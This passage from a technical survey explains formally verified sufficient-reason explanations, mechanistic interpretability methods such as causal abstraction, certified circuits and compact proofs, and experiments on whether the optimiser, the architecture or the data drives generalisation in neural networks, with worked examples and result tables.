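Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, a 2024 tool that uses an exact verifier, on MNIST digits and the German traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. They also used VeriX+ to remove unnecessary pixels from FAME's results. The allowed change was 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. The table gives the average number of features per explanation and the average time in seconds on an Apple M2 Pro processor.

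| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on the last one. Its explanations were smaller on three of them but larger on the fully connected traffic-sign network, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. The exact check afterwards removed fewer than nine features on average, so the loose bounds left few unnecessary features in the explanations here.

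These networks are tiny. The fully connected MNIST network has 20 hidden units and about 8,000 weights, and it classifies 93.76% of digits correctly. The traffic-sign networks distinguish only the ten most common of 43 signs, with accuracies of 85.93% and 90.32%.

The largest test used a network with two residual blocks, trained on CIFAR-10 to resist small malicious changes. Each pixel could change by up to 2/255, or two brightness levels. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. FAME's repeated refinement freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, compared with fewer than six without it, and took about 32 minutes per image on an A100 GPU. For the full procedure, which adds a further step, Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of only 241 freed pixels, and they do not explain why the number falls. The explanations therefore contain about 550 or 780 pixels, depending on which figure is used,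 and both are more than half the image.

Boumazouza and colleagues also cite two methods from 2025 that reduce the computation in other ways. One simplifies the network and refines the simplified version as needed, and the other trains networks to output concise sufficient reasons with their predictions.

### Networks designed for short explanations

A sufficient reason with no unnecessary features may still be larger than another sufficient reason for the same decision. Finding the smallest one is much harder, and Bassan and colleagues make it feasible by restricting the kind of network. A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up the results:

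f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n).

The features don't interact, so a verifier can find how far each one could lower the score separately. Suppose the score is 1.0, the class changes below 0, and four features can lower the score by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Letting the first three vary lowers the score by at most 0.9, so the explanation needs only the fourth. The deletion algorithm might free the fourth feature first. It could then free no others, and the explanation would contain three features. Bassan and colleagues' algorithm sorts the features by how far each can lower the score, smallest first, and then uses binary search to find how many it can free. Once sorted, 1,024 features would take about ten queries instead of 1,024.

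An additive model cannot represent interactions between inputs, so, like a network without a hidden layer, it cannot compute exclusive-or. The smallest explanations of its decisions are easy to find because it lacks these interactions, which make the search hard in other models.

### What the guarantee covers

Suppose FAME returns 225 pixels for a handwritten 7. The network is then guaranteed to classify as 7 every image that has the same values at those pixels and differs by at most 0.05 at each of the others, including any image an attacker constructs within those limits. Testing a sample of altered images cannot give this guarantee, because there are infinitely many such images and the sample can miss one that changes the decision.

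The guarantee does not cover larger changes, other photographs of the same object or a retrained network. It holds whether or not the answer is right, so there is a sufficient reason for the network's answer even when it classifies a 7 as a 1.

If no allowed change affects the network's answer, the sufficient reason is the empty set, as for f at (1, 1) when ε is 0.2. This shows that the decision is robust to those changes, but it does not explain why the network assigned that class. Boumazouza and colleagues left images with an empty sufficient reason out of their averages for the digit and traffic-sign networks.

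The pixels in a sufficient reason need not form anything a person would recognise. One sufficient reason for "ship" might consist of part of the hull, scattered patches of water and a few pixels of sky, while another might contain the outline of the whole ship. Both would carry the same guarantee, which does not establish that the network detected a hull.

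## Circuits, causal tests and proofs about mechanisms

A sufficient reason identifies the pixels that settle a decision, but not what the network does with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the quantities a network computes on the way to its answer, the algorithm that combines them, and the interventions that would give different results if the algorithm were wrong. Such an account can predict the effects of interventions, as a good explanation should. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), researchers can test these predictions by changing any internal value of a network exactly, which they cannot do with brains, economies or the weather.

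### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curved edge or a row of teeth. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections hypothesised to carry out a particular behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces both ideas to work on image classifiers. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of one classifier detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that networks consist of understandable features joined by understandable algorithms.

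These working assumptions can fail. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features in weighted combinations of units instead. Geiger and colleagues worry that even this is too restrictive. They would allow any division of a network into parts with separate mechanisms and treat each division as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

Ji and colleagues define a circuit hypothesis as a specification of the components, the variables each one reads and writes, and the operations it uses to do so. They distinguish two kinds of evidence for such a hypothesis, probes and interventions. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a variable from the activations. It shows only that the information is present, while an intervention shows whether the network uses it. In the exclusive-or network f, for example, the first hidden unit equals 2 exactly when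 both inputs are on, so a probe could read "both on" from that unit. But changing the unit from 2 to 1 does not change the class for any value of the second unit, so the decision does not depend on that information.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues define precisely when a simple algorithm is a faithful description of a network. One begins with an alignment, which assigns a group of units to each variable of the algorithm and gives a rule for translating the group's activations into the variable's value. It may leave some units out. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the alignment can translate,

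translate(network under i) = algorithm under translate(i).

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

The standard test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, then rerun it on the base input with one group of activations replaced by those from the source run. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

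Two algorithms for f both give the right class for all four binary inputs. In the "or, but not and" algorithm, the first hidden unit records whether at least one input is on, and the second records whether both are. The answer is class 1 if the first condition is true and the second is false. In the "difference" algorithm, the first hidden unit records whether the inputs differ, and the answer is class 1 if they do. The second unit is not used.

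With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first hidden unit changes its value from 1 to 2 and leaves the second unit at 0. The score becomes 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the network chooses class 1. The "or, but not and" algorithm predicts this, because at least one input is on in the source and the second unit still indicates that the base inputs are not both on. The "difference" algorithm predicts class 0, because the source inputs are equal, so this one result refutes it. If the network had chosen class 0, the result would have refuted the "or, but not and" algorithm instead.

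There are 16 ways to choose a base and a source from the four inputs. The "difference" algorithm matches the network on 11 of the swaps, for an interchange intervention accuracy of 69%, although its accuracy on ordinary inputs is 100%. The "or, but not and" algorithm matches on all 16, whether we copy the first unit or the second. It does not fit the other exclusive-or network, g, whose hidden units detect "only the first input is on" and "only the second input is on". So the test can distinguish networks that have the same sufficient reasons.

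Geiger and colleagues give a larger example in which a network receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. In a network whose weights they set by hand, this algorithm passed every test, including all 531,441 combinations of a base input with separate source inputs for the two intermediate results. In a trained network, the algorithm was not apparent from the weights, but it fit after a learned rotation of the hidden layer into new coordinates. One problem is that researchers are free to choose such maps, so several algorithms may fit the same network.

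### A worked case: addition modulo 113

The best-known complete example is a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered in 2023. It adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. It is also a standard example of grokking.

It learned to do this with angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Represent the inputs a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which are points on a circle.
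2. Multiply and combine these values to get cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), using the usual formulas for the sum of two angles.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).

The score is highest when c is the correct remainder. This holds even when the sum is 113 or more, because the extra 113 adds k full turns to the angle and leaves the cosine unchanged.

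With a single k, the best wrong answer scores only 0.0015 less than the right one. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59, so small errors in the network's arithmetic no longer change which answer scores highest.

The network's weights and activations supported this account. The table that turns input numbers into activations consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at a few frequencies, as did the weights leading to the logits. Most units in the ReLU layer followed products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. The most important evidence came from interventions. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it. If the network had been using memorised answers, removing everything else should have greatly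 increased the loss.

Like a classifier for photographs, this network produces one logit for each class, of which it has 113, and the researchers tested it on inputs they had left out of training. But it has only 12,769 possible inputs, and a formula gives the correct answer for each, so the researchers knew what kind of structure to look for. Nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a ship. This example shows that training can produce a compact algorithm that people can recover, but it gives little reason to expect one in a network that recognises ships.

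### A circuit in an image classifier

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, looked for circuits in networks trained on ImageNet. To find the circuit for "African crocodile", a typical method runs the network on a set of crocodile photographs, scores each neuron (for example, by its activation or its relevance to the output) and keeps the highest-scoring neurons in each layer. Researchers then test whether this smaller network still recognises crocodiles. But swapping a few photographs for equally good ones can produce quite a different circuit.

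Their remedy is to delete each photograph with probability p, find a circuit from those that remain, and repeat this many times. The final circuit includes a neuron if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and excludes it if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method makes no decision, and the neuron is also left out.

Suppose someone now adds, removes or replaces r photographs. With probability p^r, a random deletion removes all the changed photographs, and the changes then have no effect. A neuron's share of the runs can therefore shift by at most 1 − p^r. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, five changes can lower it by at most 0.41, which leaves the neuron in more than half the runs. Six changes might not. The guaranteed number of changes is thus

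r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

which is 5 here. Since the number of runs is finite, the guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence.

For the African crocodile, the method kept a neuron for teeth, dropped one for birds and produced a circuit with 94% accuracy. On photographs unlike those in ImageNet, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons, so they are less likely to depend on accidents of the chosen photographs. But the certificate covers only which neurons the method selects. If nearly every crocodile photograph shows a river, a neuron that detects water will remain in the circuit after any five changes to the set of photographs. The label "teeth" is a human interpretation that the certificate does not cover, and Anani and colleagues do not propose an algorithm that combines teeth with other features. Their account identifies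 components and tests whether they suffice, but unlike the account of modular addition, it does not explain how one component leads to the next.

### Compact proofs

Interventions test an explanation on chosen inputs, and it can be hard to tell how much of the network's behaviour the explanation leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring this with proofs. Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to skip most of those runs and still prove that the accuracy is at least some value b. A good explanation therefore gives a shorter proof, a higher b, or both.

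The idea was tested on 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer and one attention head, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The head finds the largest number by giving more weight to larger numbers and copying what it reads. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. With inputs of 39, 40, 39 and 39, the 40 gets about 53% of the weight. If the other three numbers were 30, it would get practically all of it. Removing the part of the attention that depends on the numbers' positions left accuracy at 99.93%.

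There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, each containing at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). Checking only these simpler sequences reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³, and the resulting proof is called cubic. Shorter proofs also use the fact that the attention weight on a number depends almost entirely on its size. A proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation does not cover. The table gives averages over the 151 networks. Proof length is the number of arithmetic operations needed to check the proof.

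| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder estimates of sums | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| Quadratic | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further saves much less length and lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more. The two sub-cubic proofs that differ only in how they estimate sums are the fairest evidence for the idea, since they take about the same number of operations. The better estimate uses the fact that some terms barely vary, and it doubles the bound. Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of a fixed kind, the bound was tighter in networks whose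 attention was closer to the simplified description.

The main obstacle is noise. A proof that replaces several weight tables with simple approximations introduces a small error in each. In practice these errors mostly cancel, but nobody has a short argument for why, so the proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way, which makes its bound worthless. This happened in a single-layer network, so the problem is likely to be severe in deep ones. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens, much as Simon and colleagues do in their theory of training.

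Unlike the generalisation bounds discussed earlier, a compact proof concerns one trained network and needs no random sample of examples, but it does need an exact definition of the inputs and the correct answers. This is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. A proof of accuracy on photographs would need a mathematical definition of "ship", which would largely remove the need for the network.

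Later work has applied the method to modular addition and to more general group operations, such as combining permutations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to choose between plausible rival explanations of the same networks. The paper's new explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier ones, which supports the claim that the earlier ones were incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation on both accuracy and simplicity. So far people have had to write the proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main barrier to using the method on larger models.

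### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim to prove that a circuit behaves like the whole network near particular images, which is a weaker goal than a proof of accuracy. Their method finds the circuit automatically and gives two guarantees about its faithfulness.

Input robustness covers changes to the image. Let f_G be the output of the whole network and f_C that of the circuit, with every other component fixed at a constant such as zero. For every image z whose pixels differ from a chosen image by at most ε, the method guarantees

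|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ.

Patching robustness covers changes to the components outside the circuit. The image stays fixed while those components take any combination of values that some input in a given region could produce, and the outputs must again stay within δ of each other. To check either guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network and give it to the same kind of verifier that finds sufficient reasons.

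The search works like the deletion algorithm for sufficient reasons, but deletes components instead of pixels. For circuits, testing each component once may not be enough. Suppose a network takes the exclusive-or of several components' outputs, three of which are x2, x1 and x1, and the right answer is x2. These three components form a correct circuit because the two copies of x1 cancel. Deleting only one copy breaks the circuit, but deleting both leaves it correct. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit must satisfy both guarantees at once, with a patching region that includes the input region, and if any mixture of allowed internal values is also allowed. Under these conditions, one pass ends with a circuit from which no set of components can be removed.

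They compared this method with an ordinary search that checks only the chosen images. Each circuit had to work for three images of one class, or three runway images for TaxiNet, a network that helps steer taxiing aircraft. The table gives average circuit sizes for input robustness, in neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the rest. The last column gives the average time to find a guaranteed circuit. The ordinary search took less than a second.

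| Network | Components | Ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that pass | Guaranteed circuit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

Most ordinary circuits stop matching the network under some input changes too small for a person to notice. For CIFAR-10, the allowed change was 0.015 per pixel, or about four brightness levels. Adding a few components usually fixes the mismatch for changes this small, but larger changes require much larger circuits. At a change of 0.05, the guaranteed circuits for MNIST contained 29 of the 34 neurons on average. Guaranteeing patching robustness on CIFAR-10 took 90 minutes per circuit and kept 66 of the 72 filters, which is too much of the network for the circuit to explain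 much.

The results also depend on the tolerance δ. The main experiments compared only the logit of the correct class, and allowed it to differ by up to 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 5 on the traffic signs. A circuit can meet this standard and still choose another class. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues also tested whether the correct class stayed ahead of the highest-scoring other class by at least half the original margin. Under this test, 73% of the ordinary circuits passed, so their poor results in the table are partly due to the choice of measure.

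These guarantees cover only three images at a time, on networks that are tiny by current standards. They show which components are enough, but not what any of them computes.

Two works from September 2026 extend formal checks to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies what attention does over a neighbourhood of inputs, but its bounds loosen as the model gets wider, with a gap of 30.2 percentage points in one layer of GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examine the substitute networks, such as sparse autoencoders, that researchers often use to identify a model's features. They prove limits on how far a substitute can depart from the original layer when words are replaced with synonyms. Special training lowered this limit by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2, but of the 20 strongest features, they could guarantee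 only two or three would stay among the strongest. GPT-2 itself contributes to this, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases.

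## Does the optimiser, the architecture or the data do the work?

A proof about a circuit covers one trained network and doesn't explain why training produced a network that works on new inputs. Theorists disagree about the reason. Some credit the optimiser. Many weight settings fit the training data, and they think gradient descent leads to unusually good ones. Others credit the architecture. They think good settings fill most of the space of weights that fit the data, so almost any method of finding a fit would work. Others credit the data, because natural images may have a structure that suits deep networks.

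### Guess and check

One way to measure what gradient descent contributes is to replace it with guess and check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network gets every training example right. The volume hypothesis holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't, so networks found by guess and check should generalise well. Volume here means probability under the distribution from which the weights are drawn. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the literature contains many variants of the hypothesis, including the claim that the volumes of different neighbourhoods in weight space largely determine which low-loss networks gradient descent finds.

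Random guessing can generalise if random weights produce the right function often enough. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trace this explanation to earlier work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues. It resembles the argument for short descriptions, but replaces the length of a function's description with how often random weights produce it. Suppose one random draw in a million computes exactly the right function, and the labels contain no noise. That function always fits, whereas a network with a true error above 10% fits 170 examples with probability at most 0.9^170, or about 1.7 × 10^−8. The chance that guess and check returns a network with an error above 10% is therefore at most 1.7 × 10^−8 divided by 10^−6, or about 1.7%.

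As with the marginal-likelihood bound, the result depends on the preferences built into random weights, so the architecture has to suit the data.

Drawing random networks until one fits the training data is extremely slow. If each network labelled every example by a fair coin flip between two classes, fitting 32 examples would take about 4.3 billion draws on average, and fitting 64 would take about 1.8 × 10^19.

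### Two experiments with opposite conclusions

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, reported that guess and check came close to stochastic gradient descent in test accuracy. According to their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. The network had to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 given 2 to 32 training examples. The same network could fit its training examples and still misclassify 10,000 test examples, but guess and check rarely found such solutions.

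However, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights of each layer. They say that gradient descent would otherwise have done much better, because most of the random networks had higher losses. They also used somewhat larger training sets to test a search that changes one weight at a time without gradients. It generalised about as well as gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis.

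Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the starting weights used by Chiang and colleagues, who drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. This makes the logits large. Once a large network initialised this way classifies an example correctly, the gradient from that example almost disappears. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the lead of the correct logit. This factor is 0.27 for a lead of 1 and about 2 × 10^−9 for a lead of 20, so training stops almost as soon as the network fits the training data.

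Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases changes the size of the logits but not which logit is highest. Gradient descent also improved almost all the networks found by guess and check when it started from their weights, although they already fitted the training data.

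They repeated the comparison with fully connected networks and small ResNets, using at most 32 examples. They attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser, because wider networks did better with gradient descent but hardly changed with guess and check. Deeper networks did worse with guess and check and no better with gradient descent, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. These results refute the claim that the two methods are equally good on such small training sets, but can't show what happens on larger ones.

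### What can be proved about width and depth

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove results for a simplified model called matrix factorisation. The learner must recover a hidden table of numbers, W*, from measurements that are each a weighted sum of its entries. There are fewer measurements than entries. The learner's answer is a product of d weight tables,

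W = W_d … W_2 W_1,

possibly with a nonlinear function after each table except the last. The width k is the size of the inner tables, and it is always large enough for the product to have any rank. Alexander and colleagues test the answer on weighted sums at right angles to all the training measurements, which fitting the training data does not determine.

A two-by-two table shows why the preference among solutions matters. Suppose its first row is (1, 2) and its second row starts with 2. The missing entry must be 4 if the table has rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other, but it could be anything if the entries are independent.

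As the width grows, the entries of a random W approach independent Gaussians, and in the limit fitting some measurements gives no information about the others. Guess and check then does no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference in their probability of success shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The theorem assumes that the nonlinearity satisfies σ(−z) = −σ(z), which is true of tanh but not ReLU. It also keeps the permitted training loss fixed, so guess and check might still work if the threshold were tightened as the width grows.

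An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent with small starting weights recovers W* in the two-layer linear case if the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Alexander and colleagues believe that together these results are the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random tables stretches one direction far more than the others, so the product is close to rank one. If W* also has rank one, a product that fits the measurements must be close to W*. The probability that a fitting network generalises badly shrinks at least as fast as 1/d. This theorem requires a linear network, a W* of rank one and size one, Gaussian weights rescaled so that their product has size one, and the same kind of condition on the measurements. Experiments on 5 × 5 tables with 15 measurements agreed with both theorems,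 including for leaky ReLU, which neither theorem covers.

The depth theorem depends on the data as much as on the architecture. Products of many random matrices tend to be close to rank one, and the target has rank one. If the target had high rank, the same tendency would make guess and check more likely to find a poor solution. Such a mismatch might explain why depth worsened results in Peleg and Hein's image experiments.

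Other theorists are more optimistic about random networks. *Deep lifts* (2026) argues that large volumes of weight settings that fit the data behave like smaller networks, which would let even deep random networks generalise. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) cites evidence that stochastic gradient descent behaves much like random sampling from the solutions that fit the data.

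### Counting the networks that fit

Testing larger training sets requires a way to learn what a typical fitting network is like without drawing networks at random until one fits. An early attempt, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), estimated volumes of parameter space for a small network separating points on spirals. The most plentiful solutions with zero training error had very high test accuracy, and more so in deeper networks. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, by E. Yang and colleagues (2026), applied methods from molecular dynamics to larger datasets. According to Pakman and colleagues, the most plentiful solutions in many of its tests did as well as networks trained by gradient descent, or better, although in one example this did not hold for wide networks.

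Pakman and colleagues suspected that these results differ from Peleg and Hein's because of the amount of training data. They studied networks whose weights are all −1 or 1, so the number of possible networks is finite. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Physicists call this count a density of states. The smallest network has 75,958 weights, so it has 2^75,958 possible settings, far too many to check.

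The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates g with a random walk. At each step it proposes flipping a few weights, computes the new accuracies A′ and Q′, and accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)),

using its current estimates. It then multiplies the estimate for its present pair of accuracies by a factor f, which discourages it from coming back. Common pairs build up large estimates until the walk visits all pairs about equally often. The algorithm then replaces f by its square root and repeats, making ever finer corrections. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks at once over overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

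The experiments used MNIST and FashionMNIST with 30, 300 or 600 training images split evenly among ten classes. The base network has one convolutional layer and two fully connected ones. The deeper network has an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many hidden units in its first fully connected layer. For networks with zero training error, g falls so steeply on either side of its peak that random sampling would almost certainly land near the peak. The table gives the test accuracy at the peak, in per cent, and gradient training's lead over it, in percentage points. Each cell lists the results for 30, 300 and 600 images.

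| Data and network | Random sampling | Lead of full-batch gradient descent | Lead of stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5, 66.6, 75.0 | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5, 70.5, 72.9 | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9, 68.7, 77.1 | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| FashionMNIST, base | 31.7, 62.1, 67.3 | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
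| FashionMNIST, deeper | 32.4, 61.5, 65.6 | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| FashionMNIST, wider | 33.4, 62.0, 68.1 | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

As the training set grew from 30 to 300 images, the lead fell in all twelve comparisons. From 300 to 600 images it fell in eight and rose in four, though the accuracy of gradient-trained networks often varied by several points from run to run. The peaks also narrowed with more data, so networks that fit the training data became more alike in test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data grow.

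The table's support for the idea that random sampling catches up with gradient descent as data grows depends on the measure. For the base network on MNIST, with 30 images, random sampling achieves 38% of gradient descent's improvement over guessing, and with 600 it achieves 83%. But the optimiser's advantage grows when measured by the ratio of errors, because a typical random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On FashionMNIST this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, which is stronger evidence of convergence. Even with 600 images, gradient descent led by at least 5 percentage points in every case, and nobody knows whether that lead would vanish with 60,000 images or with ordinary continuous weights.

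### Why small training sets lead to worse solutions

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) estimated the volume around individual trained solutions instead of counting all solutions together. They moved from each solution in 500 random directions until the training loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1, and calculated a volume from the distances. This estimate includes only weights reachable in a straight line from the solution and depends mostly on the longest distance, so it is useful mainly for comparing solutions of the same network.

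A fully connected network trained on 60 MNIST images classified 67.5% of test images correctly, and one trained on all 60,000 classified 97.7% correctly. Both networks fit the 60 images, but when Fan and colleagues measured the loss on those images alone, the low-loss region around the better network had a much smaller volume. So solutions that generalise well exist even for a tiny training set, but they are rare and sharp. More data shrinks the large regions of poor solutions faster than the regions of good ones, until the good regions are the largest left.

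In image tasks, the largest distance shrank as a power of the number of training examples D, roughly D^−0.18 for this network. A thousandfold increase in data therefore cuts the distance by a factor of only 3.6. But volume scales as the distance raised to the power of the number of weights, so with 10,000 weights the volume would shrink by a factor of about 10^5,500. Adding mislabelled examples generally produced solutions with even smaller volumes, which may explain why ordinary training does not find these bad solutions.

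The pattern failed on two other tasks, separating interlocking spirals and arithmetic modulo 97. With enough data, the solutions that training found sometimes occupied smaller regions than those it did not find. Fan and colleagues reply that many small regions can together be larger than one large region. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute by measuring regions one at a time, so counts like those of Pakman and colleagues are a better test.

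During grokking on the arithmetic task, volume fell steadily while test accuracy rose. This is compatible with the finding that generalising solutions have a lower local learning coefficient, because the coefficient measures how fast volume shrinks as the allowed loss decreases, while Fan and colleagues measured volume at a fixed loss.

### The random hierarchy model

A network can be biased towards the right functions only if the data have some regularity for that bias to match. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies one such regularity using an artificial task, the random hierarchy model. A class can appear as any of m groups of s high-level features. Each feature can appear as any of m groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. For example, a ship might appear as a hull with a mast or a hull with a funnel, and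 a hull as any of several pairs of edges. Groups that stand for the same thing are called synonyms. The groups are chosen at random, except that no group can stand for two different things.

An input has d = s^L low-level features. With n_c classes, the number of possible inputs is n_c m^((d−1)/(s−1)), which grows exponentially with d. Cagnetta and colleagues found that convolutional networks with L + 1 layers needed only about

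P* = n_c m^L

training examples to bring test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. Here are the numbers for s = 2 and m = n_c = 8.

| Levels L | Features per input | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 32,768 |

Two-layer networks, which Cagnetta and colleagues tested with L = 2, needed a fixed share of all possible inputs.

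Depth helps because a network can solve the task one level at a time. Synonyms occur equally often with each class, so a learner can find them by counting. It can then replace each group with a single symbol, which shortens the input by a factor of s, and repeat. The formula for P* comes from estimating how many training examples make these counts reliable. If each level has v different features, a class can produce a given low-level group in about m^L/(mv) ways on average, and chance variation in the rules changes this number by a relative amount of about (m^L/(mv))^(−1/2). This variation is the signal that separates groups with different meanings. In P training examples, a given group occurs with a given class about P/(n_c mv) times, so the relative sampling noise is (P/(n_c mv))^(−1/2). Signal and noise are equal when P = n_c m^L.

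As this argument predicts, the second layer of the trained networks stopped responding to swaps between synonyms at about P* examples, whatever the values of m and L.

Cagnetta and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate the causes. In the first, they changed the rules so that a low-level group on its own gave no information about the class. In exclusive-or, the smallest such task, knowing x1 alone leaves both classes equally likely. The same deep networks did little better than guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, so a hierarchy alone is not enough. In the second, they kept the original data and architecture but made training lazy. The networks again needed exponentially many examples, so how they are trained matters too.

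*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn the task with m^L examples, up to smaller factors. The network has the right group size s built in and learns one layer at a time, starting from the input. Each layer fits the class labels with a linear formula on fixed random features. The proof also assumes that groups with different meanings differ enough in how they predict the class. It does not cover ordinary training of all layers together, and the exponential scaling for shallow networks remains a conjecture. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a related result for residual networks that are also trained layer by layer but are not given the hierarchy in advance.

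In the proof by Ren and colleagues, each layer's training problem has a single best solution that can also be computed directly, so the result doesn't depend on the path gradient descent takes. Learning succeeds because the labels carry information about low-level groups and the procedure uses that information at each level.

Whether photographs resemble this model is less certain. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues take L = 3 and m between 5 and 15, which gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose values that seemed reasonable, and the resulting range is so wide that agreement is weak evidence.

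### An experiment that would separate the answers

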